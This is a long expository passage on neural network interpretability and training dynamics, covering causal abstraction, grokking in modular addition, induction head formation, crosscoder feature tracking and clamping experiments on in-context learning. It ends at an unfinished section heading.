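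Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't solve the problem. They suggest that researchers could either accept several explanations, if each is useful for prediction or control, or adopt stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network and justifying whatever an explanation leaves out. They concede that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

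These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. The same formula counts twice if it appears in two places, and many of the circuits presumably overlap. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, ignoring the added random noise, whereas modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769, so a wrong description of an XOR network has few chances to fail. But the two formulas that both passed are different algorithms, so the explanations disagree about more than location.

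The origin question requires evidence that separates the network's algorithm from the alternative we named, not a unique description of the network. On a single 12-hour circle, 9 and 3 lie directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives the Pizza algorithm no information about their sum. The Clock algorithm adds their angles as usual. Pairs that are nearly opposite should give the Pizza a weak signal but make no difference to the Clock. We can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether a network's signal from one circle depends on the distance between the two numbers, even if many other descriptions of the network remain possible.

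If two formulas for how a network computes XOR both pass every test we can think of, we haven't established which one the network runs, so it would be premature to ask why training produced one rather than the other.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction becomes much less informative if we allow any mapping between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

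1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because if every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the pattern and compute any variable in the algorithm. When we swap that variable, the mapping can compute the algorithm's new output and set the activations so that the network produces it. The mapping then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network hardly constrains the result.

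Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings matched the algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. Flexible non-linear mappings matched it almost perfectly in every layer, and with over 80% accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear mappings matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. They also matched it, less accurately, to small models that never learned the task.

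Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore an important check. If the accuracy is just as high there, the result from the trained network can't be evidence of anything that training put into it.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. In their view, saying that a network implements an algorithm guarantees only that someone could in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables, so many true claims of this kind will explain very little. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces because they have learned the general algorithm should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect similar success on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which variables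 found with linear mappings helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task.

They also note that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find some of the mappings the theorem promises. For an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, even the non-linear mappings scored only about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mappings not being powerful enough. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a mapping from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. But they measured their high scores on inputs held back from training the mappings, so contrived mappings can generalize at least to more inputs of the same kind.

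Allowing only linear mappings avoids the triviality but relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear search would miss, although they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way. They expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system, and argue that finding it requires understanding how the system learns.

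### The argument about origins

Even if these methods establish beyond reasonable doubt which algorithm a network runs, we can't explain why training produced it from tests on the finished network alone. Patching and the other tests change activations while the weights stay fixed. To explain the algorithm's origin, we need to know what would have made the weights different, and the same final weights are compatible with different answers to that question.

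These tests generally leave the weights fixed, but we can also ablate a component by setting some of its weights to zero. We then learn how the rest of the finished network behaves without that component. But training didn't produce the edited network, and we don't learn which data, starting weights or learning rate would have produced it.

The origin question is why training produced one algorithm, such as the Clock, rather than a named alternative, such as the Pizza. It is about changes to the weights, because two networks with the same architecture must have different weights to run different algorithms. If the architectures differ too, we can't compare the weights one by one, and the finished network is even less help.

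The remaining premise, that different causes can lead to the same weights, is easiest to check in the network with two weights. If it starts at u = 0.5 and v = 0.5 and trains without weight decay, both weights end at 1.5. They also end at 1.5 if the network starts at u = 1 and v = 0, trains with weight decay until the difference between the weights is too small for the computer to represent, and then trains without decay for the last few updates. Different starting weights would usually have changed the result of the first run, but they would have made no difference to the second.

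The two finished networks are identical, so every probe, ablation and patch gives the same result on both. Yet only one run ended with equal weights because it started with them. No better test of the finished networks could show which run that was, because its result would still depend only on the weights and the inputs we choose.

This proves that tests on finished networks can't always determine why training produced a particular algorithm, but they may still help. Two large networks with different training histories will almost never end with exactly the same weights, and the differences might reveal why each network learned its algorithm.

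### Traces in the final weights

The final weights can contain evidence of how the network was trained. Without weight decay, a network that ends at u = 2 and v = 1 must have started with u larger than v by 1. If we leave weight decay on until the end, both weights finish at about 1.498 instead of 1.5, because the penalty keeps pulling them down. Someone who found 1.498 could therefore suspect weight decay.

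But we can read these traces only because we have already worked out how training behaves. The difference between u and v reveals the starting difference if training used no weight decay, and we would have to learn whether it did from the training code or other evidence. A trace of a factor also doesn't show that the factor affected the outcome we care about. For large networks we rarely have anything like the formula for the final weights, so researchers have to study training to link a trace to its cause.

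Training can also erase traces of a network's starting weights. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) choose a network's starting weights so that it runs a known algorithm for classifying textures. They warn that ordinary training generally moves the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm, and they limit how far the weights can move to prevent this. If a whole algorithm can vanish from the weights, finding no trace of the starting weights is poor evidence that they had no influence. A structure that survives may be vestigial, as Saphra warned.

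### What the algorithm contributes to the loss

Another objection is that training lowers the loss, so we can explain why training produced a component by ablating it in the finished network and measuring how much the loss rises.

In the network with u = 2 and v = 1, setting u to zero raises the loss from 0 to 16, while setting v to zero raises it only to 4. This difference doesn't show that training favored u. If the network started at u = 1 and v = 0, both weights received the same gradient at every update and rose by exactly 1, so the difference in their importance comes entirely from their starting values. Ablation measures what a component contributes in the finished network, whereas each update depended on the gradient at the time.

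A component's benefit in the finished network explains even less about how it formed when the component depends on others. Removing the previous-token head from a finished two-layer transformer disables induction, and so does removing the induction head, so each appears to account for the whole benefit. But early in training, when neither head is fully formed, strengthening one may help very little, so the benefit of the complete pair doesn't explain how either began to form.

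Ablation also only compares having the algorithm with not having it. This doesn't help explain why a network learned, for example, the Clock rather than the Pizza, since both lower the loss.

Still, an accurate description of the algorithm is very useful for explaining its origin. Researchers can use it to decide which alternatives to consider and what to measure during training. It can also rule out some explanations. For example, a one-layer network could not learn the two-layer induction mechanism from any training data.

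### Running the same tests on checkpoints

We can also apply these methods to checkpoints throughout training to see when each part of the algorithm appears. But each test holds its checkpoint's weights fixed, so a series of tests lets us observe training without intervening in it. If an attention head forms just before the network's performance improves, the head might have caused the improvement, or something else might have caused both.

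The failures of the individual methods also matter more here, because they can give a wrong account of when the algorithm developed. Sutter and colleagues used the sentences about names to test a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at checkpoints throughout training. The model began to get the answers right at around step 3,000. Their most flexible mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint they tested, including the one before training began. The linear mapping improved roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A researcher who relied on the flexible mapping would conclude that training did not produce the algorithm, because it was there from the start.

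## Following the algorithm through training

To find out when an algorithm formed, researchers save checkpoints during training and compute the same quantity on each. The resulting curve can look very different from the network's performance curve. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped after about 10,000 passes through the data, but the rotation algorithm had already been growing for thousands of passes.

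### What to save and what to measure

Checkpoints can't show the order of two events that happen between consecutive saves. If we saved the modular addition network only every 5,000 passes, we would miss the whole period in which it memorizes its training pairs, which ends by pass 1,400.

Much of the change happens early, so checkpoints should be saved more often at the start. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 updates up to 143,000. Even this schedule can be too coarse. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Each Pythia update uses 2.1 million tokens, so that window runs from about update 1,200 to update 2,400, and only the checkpoint at update 2,000 falls inside it.

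Researchers often compute a progress measure, which tracks how far a particular circuit has formed. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on sparse parities, a task where a network must work out whether a few unidentified input positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Nanda and colleagues want a progress measure to change before the network's performance does, to change more smoothly, and to be causally linked to it. We can check the first two requirements from the curves, but not the third.

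A performance curve can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a network must get all five digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. If its errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises much more sharply, from 3% to 33% to 77%. Barez and colleagues report that this effect explains some apparent jumps in ability but not all of them, because some also appear in measures that give partial credit.

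A progress measure must also mean the same thing at every checkpoint. The directions that encode information in a network's activations change during training, so a probe trained on one checkpoint does worse on another. If we train a new probe for each checkpoint, we have to separate what the network learned from what each probe learned. Measures based on the network's output scores avoid this problem because each score corresponds to the same answer throughout training.

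Finally, we need the measure's value on the untrained network, because a later value is evidence of learning only if it differs from that one. The difference may be small, as it was for the flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues.

### Behind the jump in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from their description of the finished network. The network's score for each answer depends on the two inputs x and y, and a Fourier transform can rewrite those scores as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The rotation algorithm needs only waves in x + y at the frequencies of its five circles. A memorized table has no such pattern, so its contribution is spread thinly over nearly all the waves.

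Restricted loss is the loss after we keep only a constant and the waves that the finished network's rotation algorithm uses. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes good enough to work alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after we remove the waves at those five frequencies. It stays low as long as the memorized table gives the right answers for the training pairs without the rotation algorithm.

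An invented example shows why we need both. Suppose the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's score by m. With 113 possible answers, the loss is then

loss = ln(1 + 112e^(−m))

which is 4.73 if m = 0, the same as guessing. On training pairs, let m be the sum of a lead from the table and a lead from rotation. On unseen pairs, rotation still favours the right answer, but let the table favour some wrong answer by the same amount as before.

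| Checkpoint | Lead from table | Lead from rotation | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Answers on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.73 | wrong |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 1.12 | wrong |
| Late | 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 4.73 | 0.005 | right |

The training loss stays the same while the network replaces one algorithm with another. Accuracy on unseen pairs also stays the same between the early and middle checkpoints, because the table still outweighs rotation. Accuracy rises only once rotation outweighs the table. If that happens at about the same time for most pairs, the rise looks like a jump.

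The curves for the real network were less tidy, but Nanda and colleagues could divide them into three phases.

1. **Memorization (up to pass 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high. The network answers its training pairs without using the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation (passes 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network relies less on the table and more on rotation. The losses on training pairs and unseen pairs stay flat. The sum of the squared weights falls.
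3. **Cleanup (passes 9,400 to 14,000).** The loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops, and so does the sum of the squared weights. Restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off. The network is removing what remains of the table.

The jump therefore comes during cleanup, after the network has built most of the rotation algorithm. The falling weights suggest that weight decay drives both later phases, because rotation can solve the task with smaller weights than the table. Nanda and colleagues also compared runs with different settings, which is better evidence than the curves. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and with no regularization they didn't grok.

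Later research has mostly kept this picture of two competing algorithms, and one explanation of why rotation wins, based on the efficiency of the two circuits, has correctly predicted the results of new cases. But some of the surrounding claims have changed. *Beyond Progress Measures* reports that some researchers suspected grokking was peculiar to transformers until others found it in different kinds of network. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in a 2023 study could also produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, so weight decay isn't the only factor that matters. They add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to language models, which are trained with different amounts of data, weight decay and passes through the data.

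The two measures would also be poor at distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza, since they were designed to distinguish rotation from a table. In a Pizza network, the strength of a circle's signal depends on the distance between the two numbers, but on average the signal still points to the right answer. Waves in x + y would capture that average, so restricted loss could fall in either kind of network. To learn when a network came to use the Clock rather than the Pizza, we would have to measure at each checkpoint how strongly the signal depends on that distance.

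### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Nobody can describe a whole language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues described their network, so researchers track particular abilities and components instead. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. Many things, such as the model's general knowledge of the language, affect both losses, so the difference mostly reflects how much the model gains from the extra 450 tokens of context.

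*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarizes the results for 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Loss was lower on a later token in the context than on an earlier one, by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token was about 49% higher at the later position, compared with at most 16% higher before the change.

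Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there, which someone watching only the loss could easily have overlooked. The one-layer models, which can't build this two-layer mechanism, had no comparable change. This supports the idea that induction heads produced the improvement, although one-layer models also differ from deeper ones in other ways.

Each head may have formed gradually, even though the improvement was sudden. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of small, controlled cases in which many heads gradually began to behave like induction heads. Their contributions mostly added together, and only the total changed sharply.

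### What stays the same over training and scale

A circuit that researchers find in a finished model may look different earlier in training or in a larger model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

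They used four simple tasks. One was the two-name task that Sutter and colleagues also used, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The finished models do this in three steps. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name into the prediction, while another group of heads lowers the score of the repeated name.

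Models of different sizes acquired these components after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, however, some heads lost their roles while the model's performance stayed stable. One head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another, which helped to continue sequences such as days of the week, lost that role late in training just as a head in a different layer took it up.

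To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected type of head. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. An explanation of why this circuit formed should therefore focus on its three steps rather than on the particular heads that carry them out.

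This evidence has gaps. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one of the four tasks. They started from the algorithm in the finished model and looked for it at earlier checkpoints, so they could have missed a different algorithm working alongside it. They also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. All Pythia models learn from the same dataset with much the same training setup, which could also explain why the timing is similar across sizes.

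### Features across 32 snapshots

Researchers can follow features as well as attention heads. They find features by breaking activations down into directions that tend to correspond to something recognizable in the text, such as a plural noun. If they did this separately at each checkpoint, they would have no way of telling which features match from one checkpoint to the next.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this problem with crosscoders. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns one list of features for all the checkpoints together. It approximates the activations a at checkpoint t on an input x as

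a_t(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁,t + f₂(x)d₂,t + … + b_t

where b_t is a constant. The number f₁(x) says how active feature 1 is on that input, and is the same for every checkpoint. The direction d₁,t can differ between checkpoints. Training the crosscoder penalizes both active features and long directions, so if a feature is useless at some checkpoint, its direction there shrinks to almost nothing. The length of d₁,t therefore indicates how strongly the model represents feature 1 at checkpoint t.

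Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 snapshots: all 20 from before update 10,000 and 12 from later. Some features already existed in the untrained model, weakened sharply around update 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around update 1,000 and usually persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Someone who found one of the initial features in a trained model might wrongly conclude that training had created it.

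Before update 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to appear later, but the correlation was modest (0.31).

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around updates 1,000 to 5,000, before features that respond to repeated patterns as induction heads do. We would expect this order, since an induction head needs information from a previous-token head. But most of the induction features appeared between updates 10,000 and 100,000, or after 21 to 210 billion tokens, whereas Tigges and colleagues found induction heads soon after 2 billion. Both results can be right, because Tigges and colleagues scored the behaviour of attention heads, while Ge and colleagues looked for features of one layer that met a particular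 rule. A model could keep adding such features long after its first induction heads formed. The time at which a model learns induction therefore depends on what we measure.

### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Apart from the crosscoder study, all of this research began with an ability or component researchers already knew about. A model may also learn many things abruptly without anyone noticing. Suppose it learns 100 skills at different times, and each suddenly cuts the loss from 4 to 0 on a different 1% of the examples. The average loss then falls in 100 steps of 0.04 each, which would look like a smooth curve.

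Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover such steps without naming the skills beforehand. Plotting a separate loss curve for every example helps, but one example can depend on several skills. They therefore also split each curve according to how the weights moved. To a first approximation, the change in one example's loss between checkpoints is

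change in loss ≈ Σ (g · b)(Δθ · b)

where g is the gradient of that example's loss, Δθ is the change in the weights, and the sum runs over a chosen set of directions b in the space of weights. Each term is the part of the change that comes from movement in one direction. They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, added a correction for that curvature, and grouped the examples whose curves along a direction had similar shapes.

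They tested the method on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that involve carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, 51.4% of the digits needed a carry, which is close to how often a column receives one in random sums. With the new method, the best group reached 97.3%. About 36% of the new method's groups had a breakthrough after the average loss flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

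In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. People chose the final labels for these groups by inspecting examples, so this is weaker evidence than the addition result, where the right answer was known. The 97.3% is also the score of the best group, not a typical one. Scaling up would take a lot of computing resources because the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy calculations of curvature. Even when the method works, it identifies examples that a model learned together, and researchers still have to find out which algorithm the model uses on them.

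### Leftovers from early training

A training history can also correct a mistaken view of a component's purpose, as with the class-selective neurons in Saphra's example. Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing the neurons' selectivity didn't cause the expected drop in performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced the neurons to early training. To explain why they exist, we should therefore look for something that favoured them early on, rather than a benefit to the finished network.

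The modular addition network may also contain a leftover. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the part of the network that first represents the input numbers, but the later parts make significant use of only five. The sixth could belong to a circle that the network used and then abandoned, or it could never have been useful. We can't tell which from the finished network. If removing that frequency raised the loss at early checkpoints but not at later ones, that would support the first explanation.

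### What timing can't establish

Barez and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which induction heads and heads that track grammar formed during the same period of training. In that period, the models' predictions also became best at accounting for how long people take to read each word. The timing alone can't show whether one of these changes caused the others or whether something else, such as a change in the learning rate or the completion of some earlier skill, caused them all.

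Even if a circuit always forms before an ability improves, something else could be causing both. To test whether the circuit contributes to the ability, researchers have to change how it forms, for example by clamping some of the network's activations during training, and see whether the ability changes too.

Another limitation of progress measures like restricted loss is that researchers can define them only after identifying the algorithm. The five frequencies came from the finished network, so nobody could have computed its restricted loss while it was still training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took a lot of manual work, apply to one task, and can't predict when grokking will happen. Measures based on the final algorithm also miss algorithms that the network used only temporarily. If this network had briefly used circles at other frequencies, restricted loss would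 have missed them. Researchers can use the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, or track a general property such as the local learning coefficient, without knowing the final algorithm, but neither approach directly identifies an algorithm.

### What a trajectory can rule out

A cause can't come after its effect, so if a model's in-context learning had improved before it had any induction heads, those heads could not have caused the improvement. Ruling out a cause this way requires closely spaced checkpoints and a measure sensitive enough to detect a half-formed head. Otherwise, the head may only seem to have formed after the improvement.

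Trajectories can also rule out explanations of how an algorithm formed. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, excluded loss rose steadily for thousands of passes before the jump, which suggests that the rotation algorithm was forming gradually. This is evidence against an early suggestion about grokking, which they attribute to Millidge (2022), that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. If that were true of their network, we would expect little sign of the rotation algorithm until shortly before the jump. The network also learned from all its training pairs at every update, so there was no random sampling of examples to cause such movement.

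The same curves show that the network first answered its training pairs from a table, not from an unfinished version of rotation. At pass 1,400, it could already answer those pairs, but its restricted loss was still high. Explaining why this network learned rotation therefore requires explaining why training replaced a table that already worked on those pairs.

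## Intervening on the network while it trains

To find out whether one part of a circuit affects how the rest forms, we have to change that part during training. The most direct way is clamping, which means holding chosen activations at set values through every update while the rest of the network learns. Unlike activation patching, which tests a finished network, clamping lets us see how training would have gone if one part of the circuit had worked from the start.

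Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues developed the method in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) to explain why induction heads form so abruptly. They modelled it on optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control chosen neurons with light.

### Three quantities learned as a product

Their explanation begins with a model that is much simpler than a transformer. It has to learn three lists of numbers whose product matches a target. We can see the main idea with single numbers. Let the output be a × b × c, the target 1, and the loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

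(1 − abc) × bc

and changes b and c in the same way. The first factor is the remaining error, and the second is how strongly the output responds to a. If all three numbers start at 0.1, a grows at 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If we clamp b and c at 1, a grows at 0.9 × 1, which is about 90 times faster.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss changes like this:

| Updates | Nothing clamped | c clamped at 1 | b and c clamped at 1 |
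|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.434 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 0.498 | 0.210 | 0.007 |
| 400 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 800 | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 900 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without clamps, the loss barely changes for hundreds of updates and then drops. The same process causes both the plateau and the drop. Each number's gradient depends on the other two, so all three grow slowly while they are small and speed one another up as they get larger. With *b* and *c* clamped, *a* closes 1% of the remaining gap at every update, and the plateau disappears.

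The plateau comes from the point where all three numbers are zero, because every gradient is zero there although the loss is far from its minimum. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point, so some small steps away from it lower the loss and others raise it. The plateau is flatter when more parts have to be learned together. Raising all three numbers from 0 to ε lowers the loss by only about ε³, compared with ε² if there were two numbers. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

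The example also shows that clamping can reveal why a progress measure rises slowly. In the unclamped run, a takes 800 updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.47, then reaches 0.97 in another 200. With b and c clamped, it reaches 0.97 in about 340 updates and grows fastest at the start. So a was slow in the unclamped run only because b and c had not yet been learned. Someone who tracked a in that run alone would see it jump along with the performance and might conclude that a itself was hard to learn.

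### Clamping the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues then looked for such parts in two-layer transformers that contained only attention heads, eight in each layer. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that showed one of those characters again. The network had to give that character's label, so "A 0 B 1 A" called for 0. The researchers drew the labels at random from five options for each sequence, so the network couldn't memorize a fixed label for each character.

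The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity forward.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, its key and the value it will copy from the right parts of the activations.
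4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label to the output.

They trained networks with only one second-layer head and clamped different steps. In the table, "matching" includes the parts of step 3 that supply the query and key, and "copying" includes the part that supplies the value.

| Clamped | Still to be learned | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
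| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Steps 1 and 2, matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Steps 1 and 2, copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Steps 1 and 2, matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact: one in the first layer that copies the previous token, one in the second layer that does the matching, and one that copies the label to the output. Researchers already suspected the first two, but most had assumed that copying the label was easy. The main results held across five sets of starting weights.

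The curves fit the product model well, since each subcircuit learns more or less smoothly once the others work. But the curves don't prove that the subcircuits combine as a product, and Singh and colleagues say only that the interaction "may be causing" the sudden drop.

Changing the data gives better evidence that the division is useful. Increasing the number of character classes or labels delayed the drop in the loss. When the researchers isolated the subcircuits with clamps, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. This makes sense, because more classes give the network more characters to tell apart, and more labels give it more outputs to copy correctly. When they clamped only the first layer and studied the whole induction head, both changes slowed learning, and their effects could no longer be told apart.

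These results explain when the induction circuit forms and why it forms suddenly. Few other algorithms would have solved the task, so the results don't explain why the network learned induction rather than an alternative.

### Redundant heads

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the weaker heads could together make up for its loss. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%. The previous-token heads in the first layer were redundant too.

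The spare heads helped the loss drop earlier, even though the finished network hardly needs them. Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active from the beginning, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task, but later than the full network did.

The same runs partly explain why one head became the strongest. It was also the fastest to learn by itself, so it may have become the strongest by reducing the loss before the other heads could. But the second-strongest head in the full network was the third slowest to learn by itself. Heads clearly influence one another, and follow-up tests of whether later heads specialize in correcting earlier heads' mistakes gave mixed results.

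Single ablations can mislead in language models too. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from small open models made copying from context significantly worse in three of them, with 125 to 410 million parameters, but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Redundancy would explain the weak effects, but the test was coarse because it compared each head with only 24 random ones.

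The backup may also work differently from the head it replaces. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words or expressions in parallel with the heads that copy single tokens. Removing the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

### Why in-context learning appears and then fades

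In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a similar task to find out why in-context learning can fade after it has formed. They used 12,800 classes of character, and each class kept the same label throughout training. Every sequence also included a labelled example of the character the network had to label. The network could therefore either copy the label from the context or memorise it.

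Researchers swapped the two labels in the context to test whether the network relied on the context or on memory. A network that relies on the context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. In-context learning came first and dominated for a time, then gave way to memory between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

In the later strategy, the network used memory to recognize which of the labels in its context belonged to the query. If the right label appeared in the context next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. If the right label was missing, the network almost never produced it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, which we can shorten to constrained recall.

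Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend from the query to the right label and copy it, but differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy each character to the position of its label, where the query can match it. For constrained recall, they attend to the label itself and, the researchers believe, convert it into a typical representation of its class.

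Two tests on checkpoints support this account. Singh and colleagues put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. All but the very early checkpoints behaved as before, including those that still used in-context learning. When they instead put first-layer weights from an earlier checkpoint into later ones, the later checkpoints went back to the earlier one's strategy. The switch between strategies therefore depends on the first layer.

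These tests explain how the switch works, but not why in-context learning appeared at all when training ended with a different strategy. To investigate this, the researchers changed the training. They first assigned labels at random in each sequence, which made memory useless and left in-context learning as the only strategy that worked. The network got stuck on a long plateau. When they copied in the second layer from a trained constrained-recall network and held it fixed, in-context learning appeared quickly. In-context learning was therefore easier to learn when a rival strategy was also available, because learning the rival helped build the second layer that both strategies use.

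The finished network had itself gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped its second layer, so Singh and colleagues trained another network on data on which only constrained recall would work. This network's second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it from a point between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it presumably wasn't developed enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialized. When they let constrained recall form fully before switching to the ordinary data, in-context learning never appeared.

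They also used clamps to rule out two other explanations. The first was that in-context learning is a necessary step towards constrained recall. They blocked in-context learning by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, and constrained recall still developed much as usual. The second was that in-context learning came from a few heads that happened to start close to the right weights. They trained the network again without the three first-layer heads responsible, and in-context learning was only slightly delayed.

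### From a model of the race to a change in the data

Singh and colleagues put these interactions into a mathematical model that extends the product of three quantities. With single numbers instead of lists, and every target equal to 1, the loss is

L = ((1 − abc)² + μ) × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

In-context learning is complete when abc = 1, and constrained recall is complete when dbc = 1. Both use b and c, which stand for the second layer, but each has its own version of the first layer, a for in-context learning and d for constrained recall. The last term penalizes having both a and d, because the same heads can't easily do both jobs. The constant μ is the loss that remains if the network has only in-context learning.

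Suppose in-context learning is complete and constrained recall hasn't started, so a = b = c = 1 and d = 0. If μ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 and the gradient for d is −0.2, so training increases d. Once d is positive, the last term starts to reduce a. If μ = 0, the loss and the gradient for d are both zero, so in-context learning stays. To make constrained recall develop more slowly than in-context learning, Singh and colleagues gave d a list of 160 numbers and the others lists of 20. In most of their simulations, in-context learning then rose first and faded later, but in some runs the loss never left the initial plateau.

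The model suggests that in-context learning would last if whatever makes it slightly worse than constrained recall were removed. In the original data, the example in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character, so the match was inexact. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in the small networks. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers, but this is weaker evidence because it faded only slowly there under ordinary training.

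This is a much fuller answer to an origin question than the three subcircuits gave. It identifies two algorithms that both solve the task and a property of the data that favours one of them in the long run, and it shows that changing this property changes the outcome. However, the task is artificial, and the result can depend on details of the setup. With fewer classes and fewer drawings per class, in-context learning never developed. In one setup with additional layers of a kind language models normally have, it faded and then came back.

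### Suppressing syntactic attention

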